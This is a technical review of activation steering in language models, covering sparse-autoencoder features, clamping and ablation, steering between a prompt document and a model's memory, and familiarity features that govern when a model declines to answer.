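# Why suppressing a behaviour by activation steering can succeed where injecting a missing answer fails

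## What activation steering changes, and the asymmetry to be explained

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The person steering chooses a point inside the network, alters the vector passing through it, and lets the rest of the computation continue, leaving the prompt and the trained weights unchanged. In a historical appendix to *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) date the first steering vectors for text generation to 2022 and their spread through safety-focused interpretability research to late 2023.

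An activation edit can make a model more or less likely to copy a passage from its prompt, but the same kind of edit rarely gets the model to state a correct answer it did not already have. Any explanation of this difference has to start with what the edit changes.

### From a prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. If x₀ is the starting vector at one position and Δₗ is what layer l adds, then after L layers the stream holds

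x_L = x₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L

"Activations" is the general word for numbers computed along the way; in steering work it usually means the residual stream.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At the last token of a question, it compares that position's vector with the vectors at earlier positions and brings over a mix of their information, weighted by the comparison. This is how a name in a document reaches the position where the model must answer. The second part, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately, and much of what a model recalls from training seems to enter the residual stream there.

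After the last layer, the model compares the final position's vector with one stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, the logit. The model turns logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(token t) = exp(z_t) / Σₛ exp(z_s)

The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The choice depends only on the differences between logits, since adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. So an answer can disappear because its own logit fell or because another token's rose. For a particular answer to appear reliably, its logit has to exceed those of all the other tokens in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands.

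### Features and sparse autoencoders

Many researchers hypothesise that a model represents concepts as directions in the residual stream, since a single coordinate rarely corresponds to anything recognisable. They call these directions features, and think a model represents more features than the stream has coordinates by using directions that are almost perpendicular rather than exactly so.

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds the features back up:

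fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its activation, and wᵢ, aᵢ and b are learned numbers. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the activations, λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖. The penalty drives most activations to zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token.

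The reconstruction is lossy. Templeton and colleagues report that it explained at least 65% of the variance. The labels are also guesses. People or other models read the texts that activate a feature most and name what those texts have in common. A feature could respond reliably to mentions of a bridge without affecting what the model writes, and steering is partly a test of whether it does.

### Three edits

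The simplest edit adds a vector v at a chosen strength α:

x′ = x + αv

One common choice of v is the average activation on texts that show a property minus the average on texts that lack it. Another is an SAE feature's decoder direction dᵢ, which *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) uses.

Clamping fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value c, whatever the input would have produced. Templeton and colleagues split x into the reconstruction x̂ and an error term, x − x̂, then change one feature inside the reconstruction and put the error back untouched. Everything except that feature cancels, leaving

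x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

So clamping is addition with a coefficient that depends on the input. Without the error term, the edit would also remove whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and nobody could tell which of the two changes altered the output.

Ablation is the case c = 0:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Ablation does nothing where the feature was inactive. It can only remove what the model had already computed, and it doesn't require choosing a replacement.

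Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet in both directions. When they gave the model a correct Python function that adds two numbers and clamped the feature to three times its highest observed activation, the model produced an error message. When they misspelt a variable in the function and clamped the feature to minus five times that maximum, the model printed the sum that working code would have returned. The prompt already contained the two numbers and the instruction to add them, so steering did not have to supply the answer.

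Steering strength is hard to choose. Templeton and colleagues mostly set features to between −10 and 10 times their observed maximum, and usually had to go outside the observed range to get interesting effects. They suspect this is because related features normally activate together, while steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

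The arithmetic of the stream suggests why. Transformers generally rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, and as α grows,

(x + αv) / ‖x + αv‖ → v / ‖v‖

whatever x was. Later layers then receive almost the same vector at every position. The question has dropped out of the computation, and the same few tokens score highest at each step.

Steering damages answers well before that limit. Wu and colleagues had a language model rate steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction, and for containing the intended concept. As they raised the strength, instruction-following fell steadily for every steering method they tried. In earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell. A null result at one strength is therefore weak evidence that steering would fail at another.

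### One document, three requests

In an invented example, a user asks which label released a little-known record. The prompt includes a document that lists the label as Columbia, but the true answer is Decca.

Without steering, a model will probably repeat a wrong answer that a tool gives it. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency with 542 factual questions and controlled tool returns, which are the text a model gets back from a program it has called. When four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters saw a wrong return for a question they had answered correctly without the tool, they kept their answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. When their own answer was also wrong, they repeated the wrong return in 78.4–86.0% of cases. In a single test, a 70-billion-parameter model kept its correct answers in 21% of cases.

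Suppose someone steers the model away from relying on the document. The edit succeeds if the model stops answering "Columbia", even if it then answers "Decca", "Motown" or "I don't know". This is suppression, an intervention judged only by whether the targeted behaviour disappears.

When the model is inclined to answer from memory, steering it to use the document instead does require it to produce a particular word, but attention can retrieve that word from the prompt.

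Getting the model to answer "Decca" requires it to produce a particular word that the prompt does not contain. This is redirection, which replaces one answer with another specified answer, and its success depends on whether the weights can supply the new one.

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) describes a conflicted question using two answers, M, which the model's memory supports, and C, which the document supports. Varlamov and colleagues also record the verified answer, g. An edit that moves the model from C to M gives the correct answer if M = g, but if neither M nor C equals g, the model will still be wrong even when the edit works perfectly.

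Part of the asymmetry comes from scoring. Thousands of outcomes count as successful suppression but only one counts as successful redirection, so suppression would look easier even if steering were equally good at both. The gap that remains when every condition requires a specified answer still needs explaining. Copying experiments, such as those in *To Copy or Not to Copy: Copying Is Easier to Induce Than Recall* (2026), come closest to that comparison. One possible explanation distinguishes posture features, which change how a model treats the information it already has, from content features, which represent a particular thing or answer.

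### Held answers and missing answers

Decca is a *held* answer if the model can reach it from its weights or the prompt but does not currently give it, and a *missing* answer if the model can reach it from neither. If steering fails to bring out a held answer, we learn something about steering, but if the answer is missing, the obvious explanation is that there was nothing to bring out. An experimenter cannot interpret the failure without establishing which kind of answer it is.

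The easiest way to check whether a model already holds an answer is a closed-book test, which asks the question again without the document. Varlamov and colleagues did this separately for every model and every wording of the instructions. They required a best guess, because models prone to refusing would otherwise have left some categories nearly empty. As a result, a lucky guess counts as a held answer. Across three versions of the instructions, the rate at which a given model kept its correct answer varied by 7 to 15 percentage points.

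A wrong closed-book answer does not show that the right one is missing, since it is only one draw from the model's distribution. Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence. If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each try, the chance of never seeing it in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, that chance is about 5%, so if the right answer never appears in 1,000 tries, p is unlikely to be higher than 0.3%. A right answer can also appear by chance. If the answer is Decca, a model that names big record labels at random will sometimes say it, so the experimenter should check how often the model says Decca about other records.

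*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sampled on this scale, drawing 1,000 answers to each question. It tested three open models on roughly 1,700 closed-book questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong.

They then looked inside the models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Theirs took the activations for a question paired with a candidate answer and predicted whether the candidate was correct. For each question they scored knowledge as the share of pairs, one correct answer a and one incorrect answer ã, that a scoring method S puts in the right order:

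K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

By this measure, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than any score based on the models' output probabilities (57% more for Gemma, 14% for Llama). In 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

Gekhman and colleagues count those answers as known, which seems too generous for steering. The experimenter supplied the true answer, and the probe only had to tell it from the wrong ones. To state the answer, a model has to find it without that help. These cases are best kept separate from answers the model clearly holds and answers it clearly lacks, because a failed injection in them could mean either that the edit was poor or that the model cannot get from recognising the answer to producing it.

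Probes need their own controls. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) used probes on models' hidden states to predict which of the models' written conclusions were correct, measured by AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When keyword matching supplied the correctness labels, ten surface properties of the visible answer, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness about as well as the probes did (0.870 against 0.856). With more careful labels, on a 4-billion-parameter model, the surface properties were clearly better predictors (0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking). The careful labels also cut the share of answers counted as strictly correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. These numbers do not carry over to recalling a record label, which is a different task from writing conclusions, but a probe on factual answers might similarly be picking up how famous a candidate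 is.

A closed-book pass also doesn't show what happens once the document is back in the prompt. Varlamov and colleagues probed for the model's own correct answer while the model was following a wrong return, and found it near the top of the internal representation in two of four model families. In those two, the answer was available but the model didn't use it. In the others, the document may divert the computation before the answer forms. If so, steering the model away from the document could leave it without an answer to use instead.

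Even when it is well established that a model lacks an answer, a failure to inject that answer is not informative by itself, because the steering method may be weak. Wu and colleagues combined three ratings into a score from 0 to 2. Adding SAE features averaged 0.165 and clamping them averaged 0.088, while instructing the model in the prompt scored 0.894. An experimenter who reports that steering could not supply a missing answer should also show that the same edit, at the same strengths, can bring out answers the model does have.

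## Switching a model between a copied source and its own memory

When a document in the prompt contradicts a fact stored in a model's weights, both answers are already available to the model, and steering only has to change which one it outputs. Steering towards either source succeeds only if the model gives a specified answer, so the scoring does not favour suppression in this case. "Memory" here means recalled facts. Suppressing verbatim passages of training text is a separate problem.

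### How the two answers compete

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. The model can copy "London" from the prompt using attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. To answer from memory instead, it has to carry "France" to the final position and turn it into "Paris" using its weights.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) traced part of how a model recalls a country's capital. Two attention heads carried the country's name to the final position. One of them could also map countries to capitals by itself. When the researchers passed a bare country vector through its weights, correct capitals appeared among the five top-scoring tokens. So recall does not depend only on the feed-forward networks.

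Early studies treated the conflict between prompt and memory as competition between attention heads. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for heads that consistently promoted either the capital city given in the prompt or the one the model had memorised. They then scaled the output of one head of each kind to see whether the answer changed. *To Copy or Not to Copy* describes two later studies, both from 2024. Ortu and colleagues edited attention patterns in two models, and Jin and colleagues pruned selected heads to shift a model between relying on a document and relying on its memory.

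In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found that a model starts choosing between the context and its own memory before both candidate answers have formed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow an instruction either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. Then they ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. When only the instruction differed, patching layers 12 to 16 switched the answer in both directions. Swapping the remembered answer required patching layers 13 to 18 and layer 24. The document's answer came in only from about layer 24 onwards.

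In that model, the choice of source forms at about the time recall starts, well before copying finishes. Minder and colleagues hypothesise that the stream carries a binary signal after layer 16, and that later layers use it to load one answer or the other. Such a signal can select a source without containing any answer. They found this order in a model they had trained to follow explicit instructions, and a model that chooses between the sources without such instructions may work differently.

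*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* gives indirect evidence of an early decision. Its probes detected from activations whether a document agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it, most accurately in the middle layers. Some trace of the remembered answer may have formed by then, but the probes could also be detecting that a passage with a swapped-in name is odd for other reasons.

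### Building the switch

To find a steering direction, researchers compare activations in two conditions. What the direction can mean depends on how those conditions differ.

Minder and colleagues varied the instruction. At layer 16 they looked for a single unit vector u such that replacing the component along u with the one from the opposite-instruction run would flip the answer. They then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component to a fixed value c:

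h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

With c = 6 the model should answer from the document, and with c = −6 from memory. This is clamping applied to a learned direction instead of an SAE feature. They measured pair accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers correctly in both settings. Steering reached 83%, against 95% when the fine-tuned model had the instruction in its prompt, so each setting must have worked on at least 83% of questions when steered. The same vector reached 73% on the instruct model without fine-tuning, far above that model's score with instructions. They found similar one-dimensional "knobs" in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

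The knob generally worked better when the model could copy the final answer from the context than when it had to work the answer out from information given there. For example, a prompt asking for (5+1)/2 might state that the result is 7, or state only that 5+1 equals 8, leaving the model to divide by 2. Steering towards a source makes the model use it, but the model still has to do any remaining steps.

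SpARE, the method introduced in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours*, uses the model's own choices. The researchers collected questions on which the model followed a contradicting document and questions on which it ignored one. They kept the SAE features whose activations depended most on that choice and divided them into a set C, more active when the model used the document, and a set M, more active when it used memory. With cᵢ and mᵢ for the average activations in the two groups, the edit towards memory is

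x′ = x + α [ Σ_{i∈M} max(mᵢ − fᵢ(x), 0) dᵢ − Σ_{i∈C} min(fᵢ(x), cᵢ) dᵢ ]

To steer the model towards its memory, the method raises each memory feature to its usual level and removes no more of each document feature than is present. Swapping the roles of the memory and document features steers the model towards the document.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* varied whether the context was relevant to the question. Its "arbitration vector" comes from 7,642 items across 27 relations such as continent and birthplace. For example, one question asks for the continent of Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica. The relevant context falsely places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas in a sentence about gardening. The vector is the average activation on irrelevant contexts minus the average on relevant ones. In the main experiments, these activations are taken at the tokens of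 the false answer. Adding the vector should make the model treat a relevant context as irrelevant, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) also compared relevant with irrelevant documents, but chose cases in which the answer stayed the same. For example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the document states the capital or is about Canada. Because the answers match and the direction is averaged over many facts, it can encode little about any particular answer. They also tested the direction on kinds of fact they had not used to fit it.

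Afendulev and colleagues edited the model's value vectors. For every token, each attention layer stores a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information those tokens receive from it. They shifted the values at every layer while the model read the question and wrote its answer. To make the test harder, they used prompts that opposed the edit. When steering towards memory, they told the model to use the document, and when steering towards the document, they warned it that the document might be wrong.

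Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, used the simplest contrast, comparing the question alone with the question plus a contradicting passage. They averaged the final-token activations for each condition at the layer where the two conditions diverged most in angle, then added a multiple of the difference between the averages at the final token.

| Study and test | Models | Towards memory | Towards the document |
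|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, pair accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | at least 83% | at least 83% |
| *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours*, NQ-Swap, exact match | Llama3-8B; Llama2-7B; Gemma2-9B | 27→48%; 22→44%; 26→44% | 43→78%; 42→69%; 46→74% |
| *To Copy or Not to Copy*, PopQA, question first, best layer | Gemma2-2B; T5Gemma-2B; OLMo-2-1B | near 0→66%; 74%; 25% | peaks of 34%; 46%; 15% |
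| Afendulev and colleagues, share of answers switched | OLMo-3-7B; Qwen3-8B | 71%; 51% | 85%; 73% |
| Lou and colleagues, NQ-Swap, answer string found | Llama-3.1-8B; Qwen3-8B; Gemma-2-9B; Mistral-7B | 34→57%; 47→55%; 33→81%; 42→59% | 49→56%; 37→56%; 53→65%; 46→60% |

NQ-Swap contains questions whose supporting passages have a substituted answer, and PopQA contains factual questions about entities of varying popularity. Scoring differs between studies, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

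The switch clearly exists, since researchers have found it in several model families by several methods, and random edits mostly fail to reproduce it. In three of the four value-steering tests, random directions of equal length switched at most 4.1% of answers. The exception is OLMo steered towards the document, where random directions switched 24%. When OLMo was steered towards memory, they switched only 1.6%. Almost any disturbance seems able to switch OLMo from memory back to the document, but switching it the other way takes the right direction. Qwen has no such imbalance (4.1% towards memory, 3.2% towards the document).

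### Is recall harder to restore?

SpARE moved all three of its models further towards the document than towards memory, and the other methods tested alongside it were also less effective at switching answers from the document to memory than the reverse. Afendulev and colleagues found the same imbalance with value steering and with edits to the residual stream at a single layer. The single-layer edits switched 16% of OLMo's answers and 76% of Qwen's towards memory, compared with 52% and 98% towards the document.

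The main finding of *To Copy or Not to Copy* is that inducing copying is easier than restoring recall, in three ways. Inducing copying took a strength of α = −3, while restoring recall took +30. Inducing copying raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the output text is, only slightly, while restoring recall caused sharp spikes. The researchers could induce copying by editing the question's subject, the false answer or the last token, but could restore recall only by editing the false answer.

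By success rate the result runs the other way. At the chosen strengths, the correct remembered answer came back more often than the copied one appeared. When the document preceded the question, recall peaked at 54%, 70% and 52% on PopQA for the three models, and copying at 3%, 21% and 8%. (The paper is not fully consistent about such figures: for Gemma2-2B on its other question set, it gives both 53% and 42%.)

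The two tests used different kinds of document, which makes their results harder to compare. In the recall test, the document stated a false fact outright. In the copying test, it was a vague line such as "Official logs include the Dublin entry", so the model had to answer with a word that nothing in the document connected to the question. Low copying rates are unsurprising in that case. The experiment does show that restoring recall needed a stronger and more precisely placed edit.

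The attention measurements suggest why it matters where the edit is made. After an edit at the false answer's tokens, attention to those tokens eventually fell and attention to the question's subject rose. The remembered answer then became more probable than the copied one. The paper calls this "jamming". Changes in the feed-forward layers were slight and statistically weak.

At thirty times the average difference, jamming may have erased the word "Americas" from the prompt rather than switched the model between sources. The model would then answer much as it would have without the document. Applying a random vector of the same length at the same tokens would help to distinguish erasure from a real change of source.

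When the researchers edited the subject or the last token instead, using a vector built in the same way on the same kind of question, they substantially suppressed copying but failed to redirect the model to its own memory. The remembered answer was available in principle, because they had kept only questions for which the model could produce both the copied and the remembered answer.

*To Copy or Not to Copy* attributes the failure at the last token to the model having already accepted the document by then. That can't be true of models in general, because Minder and colleagues, SpARE, and Lou and colleagues all restored recall by editing the last token of the prompt. They used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whereas *To Copy or Not to Copy* used models of 1 to 2 billion, and they built their directions from different contrasts. The dependence on the false answer's tokens is probably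 specific to the vector in *To Copy or Not to Copy* or to its smaller models.

### Is the remembered answer there to restore?

There is a simple explanation for a gap in success rates. The document's answer is in the prompt for every question, while the remembered one may be weak or missing for some of them. Let h be the share of questions whose remembered answer the model can reach, and s the rate at which steering brings out an answer that is within reach. Then

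success towards the document = s

success towards memory = h × s

if steering is equally good in both directions. SpARE's results on NQ-Swap would fit this account if the models could reach the remembered answer on 60–63% of questions (for Llama3-8B, 47.5/77.7 = 61%). On MacNoise, another set with altered passages, the share would have to be 33–41%. Closed-book accuracy on the same questions would test those values directly. Exact-match scoring could produce some of the gap too, since a copied answer keeps the document's wording, while a remembered one can be right and phrased differently.

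If missing memories cause the imbalance, it should vanish on questions the model can answer unaided. Lou and colleagues kept only such questions. On NQ-Swap, the results for the two directions were within two percentage points of each other for three of their four models, while Gemma-2-9B went further towards memory (81%) than towards the document (65%). When they re-ran SpARE, it gained 25 points towards memory and 3 towards the document on Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the original study's pattern on Llama3-8B. Restricting the questions may explain the reversal, but Lou and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models and changed the scoring, counting an answer if its string appeared anywhere in the first 256 tokens.

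Afendulev and colleagues also tested only facts the models could recall, which they checked by replacing the informative document with filler text. They still found memory harder to reach than the document in every comparison, so missing memories can't explain the imbalance. Part of it may come from the opposing instructions, because the order to use the document and the warning about it may not be equally strong.

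An answer can also be present but weak. On Llama-3.1-8B, Lou and colleagues' steering towards memory produced the remembered answer on 62% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. As they strengthened the contextual evidence from level 1 to level 8, the steered rate fell from 57% to 48%, while the unsteered rate fell from 34% to 17%. Steering can recover many answers that a strong document would otherwise override, but it recovers fewer as the document gets stronger or the question harder. In one example, a model asked which continent George V Coast belongs to answered Antarctica without a passage. After reading a passage that placed it in Africa, the model answered "Africa" even at the highest steering strength shown.

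A document can interfere with a model's memory even when it offers no rival answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded a trained answer in over 60% of cases after reading an unrelated passage. In the prompting results of *Task Matters* (2025), contradicting text also lowered accuracy, even on tasks that required only the model's own knowledge.

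An edit meant to favour memory can damage recall. Lou and colleagues applied their memory direction to questions without a document, all of which the unsteered model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset.

In their tests on other datasets, stronger steering also reduced the number of valid outputs, and a switching rate means little without a count of the outputs that steering made invalid. On MacNoise, valid outputs fell from 1,047 without steering to 749 at the chosen strength, while the reported share of remembered answers rose from 47% to 72%. If those percentages refer to valid outputs and the lost ones count as failures, the rate rises only to about 52%. By the same calculation, the gain is almost unchanged on ParaConflict, a set of synthetic conflicts, and disappears on the other two datasets. Some edits towards the document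 also lose their gains this way.

### Off the source with nothing to fall back on

A model steered away from a document on a question it cannot answer from memory could keep the document's answer, guess another, decline to answer or produce broken text. How often each happens is unknown. Lou and colleagues, Afendulev and colleagues, and *To Copy or Not to Copy* all excluded such questions by design, and a literature search up to October 2026 found no steering study that tested them. What models say when they give neither the document's answer nor one from memory has to be inferred from questions they can answer from memory.

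When value steering pushed the models towards memory, only 9.3% of OLMo's answers and 1.2% of Qwen's contained neither the document's value nor the remembered one. About 20% of OLMo's answers and 48% of Qwen's failed to switch but still contained one of the two values. On known facts, then, failure to switch between the two values was more common than a third answer. Unknown facts have no remembered value to switch to, so the proportions could be very different for them.

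The result of SpARE's ablation fits general damage better than selective suppression. The researchers removed the features of the unwanted source without adding any others, and exact match fell to zero whether they were steering towards the remembered answer or the document's. They conclude that the edit removed the original behaviour without putting another in its place. But Llama3-8B gave the document's answer on 43% of questions before the edit, and removing features associated with *memory* should not have stopped it from doing so.

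One possible cause is the constant vector b that the decoder, as the paper defines it, adds to every reconstruction. The full edit adds one decoded vector and subtracts another, so b cancels. If the researchers used the same decoder in the ablation, removing features alone would also have subtracted αb from the stream, regardless of which features were removed. Adding features alone would have added αb instead, and that version also did worse than no steering.

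Studying questions whose answers the model doesn't know would require a category for answers that match neither the copied source nor the model's memory. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which examines how certain neurons affect copying, has such a category, labelled "not defined". Splitting it into wrong guesses, refusals and broken text would help. The prompt in *To Copy or Not to Copy* forbids the model to refuse by saying that it doesn't know. Other prompts allow this, and some models have features that respond to whether they recognise a name.

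*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) trained a model to fall back on its own knowledge when retrieved text is misleading. Every method it compared did better on the subset of questions that the model could answer without documents. This is consistent with the methods mostly improving access to the model's memory and adding little to it, though those questions may also be easier in other ways.

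Three tests on the same questions would settle much of this: steering the model away from the document, steering it toward the document, and supplying an answer it lacks. The questions would first be sorted by closed-book performance. No study found in the search runs all three tests. Afendulev and colleagues come closest. They steered in both directions on one set of facts, used random controls and counted damaged answers, but the model already knew every fact.

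## Making a model answer when it knows and when it does not

A model can withhold an answer by saying that it doesn't know, even when no document competes with its memory. Developers train chat models to do this, and researchers call it abstention to distinguish it from refusing a harmful request. Steering can weaken the tendency to abstain, but the model's response then depends on what information it had available.

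The softmax function shows why. Suppose an edit lowers the logits of all the tokens that would begin an "I don't know" by an amount δ and changes nothing else. If those tokens had a combined probability of P_D, every other token t goes from P(t) to

P′(t) = P(t) / (1 − P_D + P_D e^(−δ))

The denominator is the same for every t, so the edit cannot change the ranking of the possible answers. Consider the invented question about the record label again, but without a document. Suppose the model declines with probability 90%, answers "Decca" with probability 6%, and spreads the other 4% over various labels. A large δ then raises "Decca" to 60%. If the model never learnt the label and spreads the 10% over famous names, the same edit makes it answer with one of those names. Real edits also change other things, but this is the expected result of an edit that acts only on declining.

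### A default that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes declining to answer the default. "Can't answer" features, which push the model to reply that it has too little information, are active on any question unless something inhibits them. When the question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features inhibit them and the model answers. When the question asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so nothing inhibits the "can't answer" features and the model declines.

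The researchers built this account from attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributed to an output token and to other features. In the graphs, the user-assistant conversation format alone activated the "can't answer" features. "Unknown name" features, which also seemed to be active by default whenever a name appeared, strengthened that activation. Jordan's name activated features specific to him, which activated the "known entity" features.

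The researchers then tested this account by steering. Anthropic reports that the model "quite consistently" claimed that Batkin plays chess when they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, or inhibited the "can't answer" or "unknown name" features. The model did not answer "basketball", even though the researchers had identified the "known answer" features on the Jordan question. The edit gave later layers a signal that an answer was available, but no information about which one. By contrast, when the researchers replaced Texas features with California features in another question, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

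Making the model decline a question it could answer worked less well. When the "known answer" features were inhibited, the model sometimes answered the Jordan question with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features was apparently not enough to make it decline. The edits also had to be strong compared with the features' ordinary activity on these prompts, so the researchers suspected they had found only part of the mechanism. These case studies of a few prompts show that the circuit exists in those cases, but they provide little evidence of how often it decides the outcome.

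The circuit can also fail without any steering. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Several "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Recognising the name switches off the default refusal, and a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact requested.

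### Familiarity features in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, because a model can guess a fact about an unfamiliar name or miss one about a familiar name.

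For each SAE feature they measured how often it was active on the last token of a known name (f_known) and of an unknown name (f_unknown), and computed a separation score:

s = f_known − f_unknown

They scored each feature on four kinds of entity and took the one whose lowest score was highest. They found an unknown-entity feature the same way, with the sign reversed. This selects for features that respond to familiarity in general rather than to one kind of entity, such as obscure songs. The unknown-entity feature responds to "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and even "Michael Joordan", with an extra letter.

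The researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. To steer the model, they added each feature's direction to the residual stream, from the last token of the entity's name through the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every question, while the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly.

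Another edit cut refusals substantially. Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction d (scaled to length 1) from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − W dᵀd

After this, no layer can write anything along d, which amounts to ablating the direction at every layer. Removing the signal for an unfamiliar name did more to make the model answer than adding the signal for a familiar one. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the ablation covered the whole network and the addition only one layer.

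The main text gives one example of each change in behaviour. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. When the known-entity feature was turned up instead, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, although it had declined the same question without steering.

The features affect how the model retrieves facts as well as the logits of refusal tokens. Some attention heads move facts from the name's position to the end of the prompt, and these heads attend more strongly to names the model knows. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, even a known one, while adding the known-entity feature increased it. So steering a model to decline can also keep it from retrieving an answer it knows. Steering it to treat an unknown name as known makes the heads attend more to the name,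 but earlier layers have presumably put little information there for them to move.

### How many answers turned into refusals

The result of almost 100% from steering one feature is partly due to the scoring. Ferrando and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of a set of common phrases, such as a remark about lacking access to real-time information. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, using the lowest strength in the original range. They had a language model sort the responses, counting any response that contained a substantive answer as an answer, however much it hedged.

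By that rule, abstentions rose from 132 to 316 of 400 (33% to 79%). With the original phrase matching, the count for the same responses rose from 130 to 369 (92%). The two counts differ by only 2 on the unsteered model but by 53 on the steered one. The larger gap could arise if the steered model apologises and then guesses anyway, or if it produces garbled text that contains a refusal phrase. The stricter count is probably closer to the truth, because the sorting model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.94 for abstention (the average of its accuracy on abstentions and on everything else) on 574 responses that two people had labelled independently.

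An increase of 46 percentage points is still large. Che and Li then tested how much it depended on the strength of the edit. On another 400 questions from the same pool, they set the unknown-entity feature to a chosen value only at the last token of the name. One value was near the 95th percentile of what the feature reaches without steering. The other was the value produced by the original steering, almost four times the highest they observed without steering.

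| Edit to the unknown-entity feature | Value at the name | Tokens edited | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steering | about 118 | end of the name to end of the prompt | 132→316 |
| Single-token edit, extreme value | about 117 | end of the name only | 148→196 |
| Single-token edit, natural value | about 15 | end of the name only | 148→154 |

When set to a value the model might produce itself, the feature made almost no difference. The table also shows that applying the same value at the name alone adds 12 percentage points, while the full edit adds 46, which suggests that the tokens after the name account for most of the original effect. Those tokens come just before the model's reply, so an edit there could trigger a refusal directly, without the model treating the name as unfamiliar.

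### Steering through a feature and using it

Che and Li conclude from this that the change in behaviour shows someone can control the model through the feature, but not that the model normally relies on the feature to decide whether to answer. The original steering adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. An edit that large can affect any later computation that is at all sensitive to the vector's direction, including computations that the feature does not affect at its normal values.

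To test normal reliance, they paired 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. Without any edit, the model abstained on 41 more of the unknown questions. They then exchanged the feature's values within each pair. "Installation" gives the known question the value from its unknown partner, and "removal" does the opposite:

installation = (abstentions gained on known questions) / 41

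removal = (abstentions lost on unknown questions) / 41

If the feature accounted for the whole difference, both fractions would be 1. They were 0.12 and 0.07 for the unknown-entity feature, and 0.05 and 0.20 for the known-entity feature. These correspond to net changes of 5, 3, 2 and 8 questions, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero. The method can detect an effect, since with a direction for refusing instructions, a value from the natural range raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 prompts.

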